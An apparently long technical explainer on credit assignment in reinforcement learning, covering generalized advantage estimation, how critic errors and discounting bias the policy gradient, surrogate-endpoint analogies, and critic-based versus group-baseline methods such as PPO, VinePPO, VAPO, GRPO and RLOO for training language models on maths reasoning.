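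The guarantee of zero credit for ineffective actions also depends on an assumption about chance. The method reuses the random events of the original episode only where the state and action stay the same, and draws new ones everywhere else. Suppose the coin toss on the luck branch comes after the last action, and the agent wins. Redrawing the last action changes it half the time, and each change triggers a new toss, which the agent may lose. The ineffective action therefore gets a credit of 3/16 in this episode, and the credits from wins and losses cancel only on average. If the toss would have come out the same whichever action the agent took, the credit should be zero. As in the drug example, we can't tell from data whether it would have.

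### Skill versus luck in simulation

Li and colleagues tested their method on a 100-step version of the task, in which the lucky reward arrives at the second step, so the last action can't affect it. They compared the method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight other ways of assigning credit, using 50 random seeds for each condition. Without noise in the rewards, several other methods did as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the Shapley method did best, while PPO and REINFORCE failed.

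This pattern fits the explanation that shared noise cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. If a replay changes one action but leaves most states and actions the same, the two returns share most of their noise. The result was even clearer in a task where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

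The method has to simulate the alternatives, which requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, so it doesn't apply to a robot or a patient. In the skill-and-luck task, Li and colleagues used one simulated alternative for each real episode. This doubled the number of steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On a task that required a long chain of correct actions, they used 16 alternatives per episode. The method learned in fewer episodes than the others, but it didn't reduce the total number of simulated steps.

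Credit also depends on the reference policy. In a small gridworld, Li and colleagues calculated the credit for each step of a successful 13-step episode, in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the reference policy acts at random, nearly every step gets a similar share, because a mistake anywhere could have prevented success. When the reference policy always takes the shortest route to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost nothing, because it would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the reference policy would not have made.

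Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the reference during training. An action the agent nearly always takes therefore gets little credit, even if the outcome depends heavily on it. Its advantage likewise shrinks towards zero.

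## Generalized advantage estimation and the bias of a wrong critic

Agents with a critic usually limit the influence of luck by a simpler method than replaying an episode or summarising it in hindsight. They observe some of the rewards after an action and use the critic to predict the rest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed the version that PPO normally uses. Its estimate averages to the true advantage if the critic is exact, but some of a wrong critic's error can bias the comparison between actions, and subtracting a baseline can't remove that bias.

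### From TD errors to GAE

The building block is the TD error (for "temporal difference"). It takes the reward that follows an action, adds the discounted prediction for the next state, and subtracts the prediction for the present one:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V is exact, this averages to the advantage, as in the derivation of Kakade and Langford's formula.

A single TD error uses one observed reward. To use k of them, we add up k TD errors with the usual discounts, and the predictions in between cancel:

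δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

With a small k the estimate relies mostly on the critic. With a large k it relies on observed rewards, along with their luck. GAE averages over every k, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The TD error l steps ahead appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

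Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

At λ = 0 only the first TD error remains, while at λ = 1 the sum is the full return minus V(sₜ), as in REINFORCE with a baseline. Because Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁, a single backward pass through the episode is enough to compute every advantage.

With an exact V, the mean of the estimate is the advantage for any λ. The first TD error averages to A(s,a), and each later one averages to zero because the policy chooses the later actions and its advantages average to zero in every state. The later errors are uncorrelated with the first and with each other, so each only adds variance, which comes from randomness in the environment and in the later actions. An agent with a perfect critic should therefore use λ = 0.

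Schulman and colleagues write that an action's effect is "confounded with the effects of past and future actions". In causal inference, this is called noise rather than confounding, because the other actions don't shift the average.

They also define when an estimator adds no bias. They call it "γ-just" if it gives the same expected update as the true discounted advantage:

E[ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] = E[ A(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

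An advantage estimator adds no bias to the policy gradient if it has the form Q̂ − b, where Q̂ may use the whole episode but must average to Q(s,a) for every state and action, and b may use only what came before the action. The proof is the same as for baselines.

Even the raw return is γ-just, so the condition is weaker than being right about the advantage.

### The two roles of a critic

The critic predicts V(s) + e(s), where e(s) is its error in state s. The error is zero once an episode has ended, because nothing is left to predict. The critic's error changes each TD error by γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ).

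In the GAE sum, the error of every later state appears twice. The state l + 1 steps ahead first serves as the end point of one TD error, which contributes γ(γλ)ˡe. It then serves as the starting point of the next TD error, which contributes −(γλ)ˡ⁺¹e. Together these make γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ˡe. The expected error of GAE after action a in state s is therefore

−e(s) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | s, a ]

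The term −e(s) is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. The sum remains because it depends on which states the action leads to.

The critic serves as a baseline for the current state and as a substitute for later rewards. If its prediction for a state is wrong, even wildly, the error changes only the noise in the update for the action taken there. But the same error biases the update for the action that led there, because it is counted as a consequence of that action. Only λ = 1 removes this bias altogether.

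*SeeUPO* bounds the bias of GAE by (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ) times the critic's largest error. Adding the absolute values of both terms above gives the same expression, so the bound includes the harmless term. At λ = 1 the bound equals the critic's largest error, although the critic adds no bias to the gradient.

Without discounting, the bound is twice the largest error for every λ below 1, because the weights (1 − λ)λˡ add up to 1. In a long episode, raising λ moves weight on the critic's errors to later states without reducing the total. This reduces bias if the episode ends before reaching those states, or if by that point the agent is in much the same situation whichever action it took.

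A critic that makes the same error in every state can still bias learning when actions affect the length of the episode. Suppose it overrates every state by 10, with no discounting and λ = 0.95. An action that leaves 10 more states before the end gets a bonus of 10 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 4, while one that leaves 100 more gets about 9.9. The agent therefore learns to prolong its episodes, and it would learn to end them early if the critic underrated every state.

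Even as a baseline, the critic is safe only if it has not been trained on the episode it is evaluating. That training would give it information about the actions taken, which a baseline must not contain. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy first and the critic afterwards. In the extreme case they describe, a critic that overfits the latest data predicts every reward perfectly, so all TD errors are zero and the policy doesn't change.

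### A wrong prediction one step ahead

In this version of the running example, the reward is delayed by one step and there is no discounting. Going right leads to a state truly worth 102, and going left leads to a state truly worth 100. The critic's value is correct for the first state but is 105 for the second. Its value for the starting state is 101, which is correct at p = 0.5.

After going right, the first TD error is 102 − 101 = 1 and the next is 102 − 102 = 0, so the estimate is 1 for any λ. After going left, the first is 105 − 101 = 4 and the next is 100 − 105 = −5, so the estimate is 4 − 5λ.

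| λ | Estimate for right | Estimate for left | Gap | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gap is −3 + 5λ, so the agent learns to go the wrong way for any λ below 0.6. If the critic predicted 90 for the starting state instead of 101, both estimates would rise by 11 and the last two columns would stay the same.

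The critic's error first gives going left 5 too much credit. The second TD error corrects this using the actual reward, and λ sets how much of the correction reaches the earlier action.

The correction weakens as the delay between the choice and the reward grows. Suppose the reward arrives n steps after the choice and the critic overrates every state on the left branch by 5. The gap becomes 2 − 5(1 − λⁿ). With λ = 0.95, the gap is 1.75 at n = 1 and 0.15 at n = 9, and it has the wrong sign from n = 10 onwards.

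Errors of this kind need not last, because the critic keeps learning. An agent that wrongly prefers left often visits the overrated state and receives 100 each time, so the critic lowers its prediction. Underrating is more persistent because the agent avoids the underrated state. If the critic rated the right-hand state at 97 and the left-hand state correctly, the gap at λ = 0 would again be −3, but the agent would then seldom make the visits needed to correct the error.

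Schulman and colleagues' experiments suggest that real critics are informative but wrong. They trained simulated robots with different values of λ and averaged the results over several runs. The best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for walking on two legs. For standing up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly. If the critics had been exact, λ = 0 should have performed best, and if they had carried no information about later rewards, there would have been no reason to prefer 0.96 to 1.

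### An effect on a predicted outcome

With λ below 1, GAE measures partly what an action does to the return and partly what it does to the critic's prediction of the return. In the example with one step of delay, the estimated gap is

λ × 2 + (1 − λ) × (−3)

where 2 is the effect of going right on the reward and −3 is its effect on the prediction. Both are genuine interventional contrasts if the agent draws its own actions. Going left really does raise the critic's prediction by 3. This is a different failure from confounding, where the comparison between actions is unfair. Here the comparison is fair but the outcome is partly the wrong one.

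Lal likens the TD error to the residual in a regression-adjusted estimate of a treatment effect. The comparison fits the baseline V(sₜ) but not the prediction for the next state, which stands in for an outcome not yet observed when the estimate is made.

Medical researchers do this when the outcome they care about takes years. A trial of a cancer drug may measure tumour size as a surrogate endpoint instead of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which is that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* explains that the criterion was meant to let a test for an effect on the surrogate also serve as a test for an effect on the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that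 a marker can meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another.

Economists have brought this idea closer to what a critic does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one. They estimate the prediction from one group of people, whose treatment they don't need to know, and use it to fill in the missing long-term outcomes in an experiment. This closely parallels what an agent does at λ = 0.

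| | Job-training study | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The training programme | The action |
| Short-term outcome | Work and earnings in the first quarters | Reward and next state |
| Long-term outcome | Employment over nine years | Return |
| Surrogate index | Predicted employment | r + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is the critic's prediction |

Athey and colleagues prove that the average effect on the index equals the average effect on the long-term outcome under three conditions. The comparison between treatments must be unconfounded. The surrogates must satisfy Prentice's criterion, given what was known before treatment. The third condition, which they call comparability, is that the relation between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the data used for the prediction as in the experiment.

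An on-policy agent satisfies the condition on confounding because it draws its own actions. If the critic receives the full state of a Markov decision process, Prentice's criterion also holds, because the next state then contains everything about the past that matters for later rewards. Comparability is the condition most likely to fail, since the critic may have been trained on an older policy that earned more from the same state, or may never have been trained on the states that a new action leads to. The theorem also assumes that the critic has learned the relation accurately.

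These conditions are sufficient but, as the error formula shows, not necessary. At λ = 0, the expected gap between two actions' advantage estimates is correct if the critic's error in the next state has the same average after both actions. In the example, a critic that is 5 too high on both branches leaves this gap unchanged.

Prentice's criterion fails if the critic's input leaves out too much, and more training then doesn't help. In the earlier example of the guide and the two doors, the input didn't show whether the agent had asked the guide. The critic's prediction at the doors is therefore the same either way and cancels from the comparison, so the GAE gap is −1 + 10λ however long the critic trains. At λ = 0.95 this is 8.5, close to the true 9 because the reward comes so soon.

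*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause influences both the surrogate and the outcome, even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. For example, a product change might raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

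Athey and colleagues' example of a misleading surrogate comes from advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advert produces many clicks but no extra interest in the product, so an analyst who uses clicks as the surrogate will overrate it. An agent is especially exposed to this problem because it keeps shifting towards whichever actions raise the critic's prediction, including actions the critic overrates, rather than evaluating one treatment chosen in advance.

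However, the agent can check its surrogate, unlike researchers who never observe treatment and long-term outcome for the same people. Athey and colleagues show that no data can reveal a violation of their assumptions in that setting. An agent that finishes its episodes records the action, the next state and the return together, so it can compute the gap between two actions at λ = 0 and at λ = 1 from the same episodes. If the two results differ by more than the noise, that is evidence of a biased critic.

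Surrogates remain attractive because they are precise as well as quick. Athey and colleagues tested their surrogate index on a job-training experiment in California whose nine-year results were already known. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years. The estimate is more precise for the same reason that GAE has low variance at small λ. A prediction excludes the random variation that later events add to the outcome.

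### What discounting does to the contrast

People often describe the discount γ in the GAE formula as a second parameter for trading bias against variance. Unlike the bias from λ, the bias from γ doesn't depend on errors in the critic.

Schulman and colleagues take the goal to be the undiscounted sum of rewards and use γ only to reduce variance. They split the advantage by delay. The effect of an action on the reward l steps later is

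E[ rₜ₊ₗ | s, a ] − E[ rₜ₊ₗ | s ]

and the discounted advantage is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by γˡ. An effect that arrives much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action almost disappears.

If all effects were equally delayed, discounting would only rescale them. But when one action is rewarded early and another late, discounting can change which looks better. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 at once and going right gives a reward of 2 after 100 steps. Right is better by 1. With γ = 0.99, the 2 shrinks to 0.73, so left appears better by 0.27. The agent learns to go left even with an exact critic, because the critic predicts these discounted values. Raising λ to 1 doesn't change this, because the observed rewards are discounted in the same way.

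Discounting biases the estimate if the designer cares about the total reward, because it gives too little weight to later rewards. The discounted contrast is the right one when a reward in 100 steps really is worth less to the designer than the same reward now, as money is when interest rates are positive.

In the robot experiments, the best γ (0.99 to 0.995 for the walking robot) was higher than the best λ. Schulman and colleagues think this is because λ introduces far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate. Each simulation step lasted 0.01 seconds, so these values of γ correspond to a horizon of one to two seconds, which is probably long enough to cover most of a single movement's effect on a robot's balance.

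Studies of surrogates offer a similar contrast between ignoring late effects and predicting them. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index built from early data gave effect estimates that were indistinguishable, after the first month, from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some companies use the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect. This method works only if the ratio of late to early effects is about the same for every change they test.

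### The discount that implementations leave out

The policy gradient theorem includes a factor γᵗ in the update at step t, which gives later visits less weight, in addition to the discount inside the return. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight omit γᵗ. Only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission.

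Leaving out the factor γ^t changes how much each state counts in the update, but not the contrast between actions within a state. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, with a separate parameter for each, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The gradient of the discounted return has a factor of γ in both components, and the gradient of the undiscounted return has it in neither. The usual update has it only in the component for the first choice. Nota and Thomas prove that this update is not the gradient of any function.

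They also constructed a case in which the omission leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it favours the same action everywhere. Always choosing action 1 gives rewards of 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing action 2 gives −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts for each decision. The correct discounted gradient includes only the first state, so it favours action 1. The usual update gives both decisions full weight. The second decision's contribution is twice as large as the first's and favours action 2, so the agent ends up always choosing action 2.

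That example is extreme, although Nota and Thomas say similar ones exist for γ = 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. They concede that methods without the factor work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives a partial explanation: the usual update differs by at most a constant times 1 − γ from the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is what most designers want. If γ rises towards 1 at a suitable rate as the step size shrinks, the method keeps the standard convergence guarantees for the undiscounted goal.

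### Settings for language models

Recent work on language models mostly avoids these problems by setting γ = 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that all tokens in a single response matter equally. SeeUPO proves that group baselines give an unbiased REINFORCE gradient when returns are undiscounted, so they are compatible with this setting.

Sources agree less on λ. The guide gives 0.95 as standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it a common starting point. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values for language models because of the bias, and used λ = 1 themselves.

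This choice matters more for language models than it did for robots because the responses are long. A walking robot receives a reward at every step, but a language model often receives a single reward at the end. The table shows how much weight that reward has in the advantage of an earlier token.

| λ | 100 tokens before the reward | 1,000 tokens before the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 |
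| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When λ = 0.95 and the reward comes at the end of a long response, the table shows that the actual reward affects only the last few dozen tokens, and the critic's predictions replace it for everything earlier. This is the opposite of the guide's description, which is that the setting relies mostly on the critic but uses actual returns to correct for distant effects. The guide justifies the setting on the grounds that the critic becomes accurate after initial training, so the case for 0.95 depends on how accurate critics for language models are in practice.

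An agent can also use different values of λ for the policy's advantages and for training the critic. Schulman and colleagues trained their critic to predict full returns, and noticed no difference with targets that partly used its earlier predictions. Venkatraman and colleagues used full returns for both the advantages and the critic. A bad critic therefore adds only noise to their advantage estimates, but those estimates also include the randomness of every later token.

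## Learned critics and group averages in practice

A critic's errors add noise to the policy gradient when λ = 1 and usually add bias as well when λ is lower. Measuring these errors takes a lot of computation because the true value of a state is an average over many possible futures.

### Early measurements

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the critics of PPO and a related algorithm on simulated robots. With GAE, a critic learns from targets that include its own earlier predictions. On a walking task, the critics matched these targets closely, even for states held out of training, but they were off by about 50% from the true values. A low training loss therefore did not mean that a critic's value estimates were accurate.

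Ilyas and colleagues also compared gradient noise with no baseline, with the critic as the baseline, and with a nearly exact value function fitted to five million samples from the current policy. The nearly exact function reduced noise much more than the critic did. With the roughly 2,000 samples that agents normally use for an update, the critic was only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with one.

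The reduction in noise seems too small to explain such a large gap in reward. The baseline may also have changed which actions the agents committed to, an effect that Chung and colleagues found in bandits. Another possible explanation is that the agents without a baseline learned from raw returns, so they probably also lost the critic's predictions of later rewards.

### Checking a critic against repeated rollouts

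In text generation, researchers can restore any state exactly by giving the model the same text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this to check PPO's critic. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B, an open language model, on competition maths problems and divided its responses into reasoning steps. From each step they generated 256 continuations, and they treated the share that reached the correct answer as the true value of the state at that step. This estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

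The table compares the critic with a simpler estimate, the success rate of nine fresh continuations.

| Test | PPO's critic | Nine continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the reference | Few at first, rising to 65% | 70–90% |
| Picking the best of five possible next steps | Near chance for most of training | High accuracy |
| Error towards the end of a response | Grows | Shrinks |

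The critic nearly failed the second test, which comes closest to measuring the contrast between actions. But it had passed the usual check, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for.

These results are compatible because a critic can also raise explained variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that distinguishes only these two kinds of problem explains 81% of the variance in reward, although it can't tell a good step from a bad one. In the terms used earlier for *Breaking Habits*, it has learned the contrast between states but not between actions.

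The first test favors estimates from nine continuations more than it appears to. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05. The high scores must come mostly from states where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, where nine continuations are enough for an accurate estimate.

### A randomised experiment on each step

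VinePPO trains without a critic. It estimates the value before and after each reasoning step from nine sampled continuations at each point, then uses the difference as the advantage for every token in that step.

This is a small randomised experiment. The treatment group continues from text that includes the step, while the control group continues from text that stops just before it, so the model draws a new next step from its policy. Both groups share the same earlier text, and fresh random draws decide everything later, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison. Because the chosen tokens fully determine the text and the reward comes only at the end, the difference in success rates is an unbiased estimate of Q(s,a) − V(s), where the action a is the whole step.

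The estimate is also noisy. If six of nine continuations succeed with the step and three of nine succeed without it, the estimated effect is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 180 continuations in each group. Training can use fewer because it averages over many steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even one continuation per state worked fairly well, although three were better and nine better still. The method corresponds to GAE with λ = 0, but it avoids the usual bias because its prediction errors average to zero after every action.

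VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and two group-based methods on both models and both maths datasets tested. PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, so comparing them isolates the effect of those estimates. Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. With VinePPO, the larger model still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third.

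The number of tokens to sample grows quickly with the length of a response. If a response has ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step produces about 50 times as many tokens as the original response. With 100 steps, it produces about 450 times as many. A model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would need much longer steps or fewer continuations.

### Why critics failed on long reasoning

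PPO broke down on long chains of reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths with λ = 0.95. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to two problems with the critic. The first was that they had followed common practice and initialised it from a reward model, which is trained to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Plots of the critic's predictions against token position showed this pattern, and the estimated advantages were too high for early tokens.

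Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model wrote less because it came to favour early tokens. The earlier analysis of GAE suggests a more precise explanation, since an agent learns to end its episodes early when its critic underrates every unfinished state. If the critic predicts −0.5 throughout a long unfinished response whose true value is 0, stopping gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.5.

The second problem was that, at λ = 0.95, the critic's training targets for early tokens included almost none of the final reward, so the critic learned mainly from its own predictions, like the critics that Ilyas and colleagues had tested.

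The repaired method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on complete responses from a fixed policy before the main training. It also uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The scores below are the percentage of AIME problems solved in a single attempt, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| Pretrained critic, one λ | 29.4 |
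| GRPO | 35.8 |
| Pretrained critic, two values of λ | 41.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 49.0 comes from a run with twice the length limit, so it isn't directly comparable with PPO's 5.6.

A further test varied the policy's λ and kept the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so the only unbiased setting, λ = 1, did worst. Venkatraman and colleagues, who used λ = 1 in their main experiments, saw something similar in a side experiment on reasoning puzzles. Lowering λ to 0.999888, which leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight at the first of 8,192 tokens, clearly improved the results. Accepting a little bias to reduce noise seems worthwhile, provided that the critic is reasonable.

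Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. Their derivation shows this only when the value function serves as a baseline, not when it substitutes for later rewards.

They judged the critic by its training loss and explained variance. VinePPO's tests showed that a critic can score well on explained variance yet rank steps almost at random, so the improvement in AIME scores is better evidence that the repair worked than either measure.

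*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, extended the method by combining both repairs with several other changes, then removed them one at a time. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no critic.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without λ adjusted to length | 45 |
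| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Of VAPO's changes, the three that concern the critic or λ mattered most. Its ten-point lead over DAPO is not due only to the critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, VAPO still led by four points.

*VAPO* sets the policy's λ according to the length l of each response:

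λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

A response of 10,000 tokens gets λ = 0.998. The final reward then has a weight of 37% for a token 500 tokens from the end and practically none for tokens in the first half. At any length, the reward directly informs roughly the last twentieth of the response. For most tokens, the advantage therefore measures an effect on the critic's prediction, and the method's success would be hard to explain if those predictions did not distinguish better steps from worse ones.

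### Group averages

GRPO avoids these problems by replacing the critic with a group baseline, the average reward of K responses to the same prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average of the other K − 1, so the baseline doesn't include the reward it is subtracted from.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The group average is 0.25.

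| Response | Reward | Reward minus group average | Average of the others | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

Every number in the third column is three quarters of the number in the last. To see why, write R for a response's reward and b for the average of the others. The group average is (R + (K − 1)b)/K, and subtracting it from R gives

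((K − 1)/K) (R − b)

This is the factor found earlier for the expected gradient, but it holds in every group, not just on average. If K is fixed, a slightly larger step size makes the methods identical. This applies to GRPO without its division by the standard deviation.

A group average is a noisy estimate of V for the prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that if the model solves a problem half the time, the leave-one-out baseline has a standard error of 0.19 with eight responses and 0.13 with sixteen. Unlike a critic's error, this error is independent of the response being evaluated, so it can't bias the expected gradient.

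### One number for a whole response

A group method compares one complete response with what the model would normally have written for that prompt, and it gives every token in the response the same advantage.

Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and one of its correct responses has three steps. The group method's baseline is then 0.25, and repeated rollouts might show the following chances of success.

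| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Effect of the step | Credit from the group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful opening | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Key idea | 0.90 | +0.70 | 0.75 |
| Final calculation | 1 | +0.10 | 0.75 |

The three effects add up to 0.75, the response's total advantage. The group method gives this total to every step, including the one that made success less likely. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their model's responses had little or no effect on the chance of success, so most of the credit in a typical response goes to tokens that contributed little or nothing.

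The expected gradient is still correct because the effects of earlier tokens act as a baseline and those of later tokens average to zero. But in any one response, the effects of the other tokens obscure a token's own effect.

### The bias in mixed groups

The title *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the constant-factor result. In the paper, rewards are 0 or 1, and p is the model's true chance of solving a prompt. The true advantage of a response is its reward minus p, and the group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group average. A prompt is hard if p is below one half and easy if p is above one half.

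Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only mixed groups, which contain at least one correct and one incorrect response. In all other groups, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Within mixed groups, they prove that the group-relative advantage is too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Leaving out the groups where every response failed makes a hard prompt look easier than it is, so the average baseline in the remaining groups is too high. They also state that the average error over all groups is zero.

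If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, the average baseline is 0.176 instead of 0.1, so the advantages are too low by 0.076 on average.

| Average advantage | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Group average, all groups | 0.79 | −0.09 |
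| Group average, mixed groups | 0.79 | −0.17 |
| Leave-one-out, all groups | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out, mixed groups | 0.90 | −0.19 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In this example, the credit is 0.79 instead of 0.90 entirely because of the factor 7/8, which the leave-one-out average removes. A group with a correct answer to a hard prompt almost always contains incorrect answers too, so considering only mixed groups barely changes the credit for that correct answer.

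The restriction does make incorrect answers look over-penalised, with an average advantage of −0.17, because it excludes groups with no correct answer. Nearly half of the incorrect answers come from those groups and get an advantage of zero. Including them brings the average to −0.09, again 7/8 of the true value. The expected on-policy gradient is therefore 7/8 of the true one for this prompt and every other.

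This remains true if the training system discards unmixed groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Groups from hard prompts are kept less often, but each kept group produces a proportionally larger update, so the two effects cancel apart from a scale factor common to all prompts. If the system instead resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group, the effects would not cancel, because hard and easy prompts would get extra weight.

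So the theorem is right about the advantages in mixed groups, but it doesn't prove Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models learn too little from hard prompts. Their remedy tracks the model's success rate across batches and gives harder prompts more weight. It improved GRPO and several variants on five maths benchmarks. The gains may well be real, but the method probably helps by changing which prompts the training emphasises, not by correcting a biased gradient.

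### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form for large groups. An improvement in the success rate p of a prompt counts with the weight

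1/√(p(1 − p))

which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01. Training then maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Both goals are best served by solving every prompt, but they set different priorities on the way there.

Groups are small in practice, which limits the distortion. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33, when one response differs from the other seven, to 0.5, when the group splits evenly. The weight therefore stays between 2 and about 3, so an extreme prompt counts at most about 1.5 times as much as an evenly balanced one. The factor of five calculated earlier for a prompt solved 99% of the time applies only when the standard deviation is exact.

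Liu and colleagues found a second distortion. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. A model can therefore reduce the penalty on its mistakes by writing more. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined had the same flaw, and they note that it predates GRPO.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards. The resulting advantage is the RLOO advantage times (K − 1)/K. In training on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO kept incorrect responses much shorter than GRPO did, without losing accuracy. The change in length most likely comes from removing the division by length, but the experiment removed both divisions together, so it doesn't show what dividing by the standard deviation contributed.

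### Methods in use in late 2026

Group methods are still the usual choice for training language models to reason. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the variants of GRPO that a practitioner will meet. Group methods are simpler to run because they do without a critic, which is typically a second model about as large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory for a critic at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

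The case against critics rested partly on experiments with bad settings. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularise training without a critic, compared only two values of λ, 0.95 and 1. Setting λ to 0.95 almost erases the final reward in a long response, while setting it to 1 gives up the noise reduction a critic can offer through bootstrapping.

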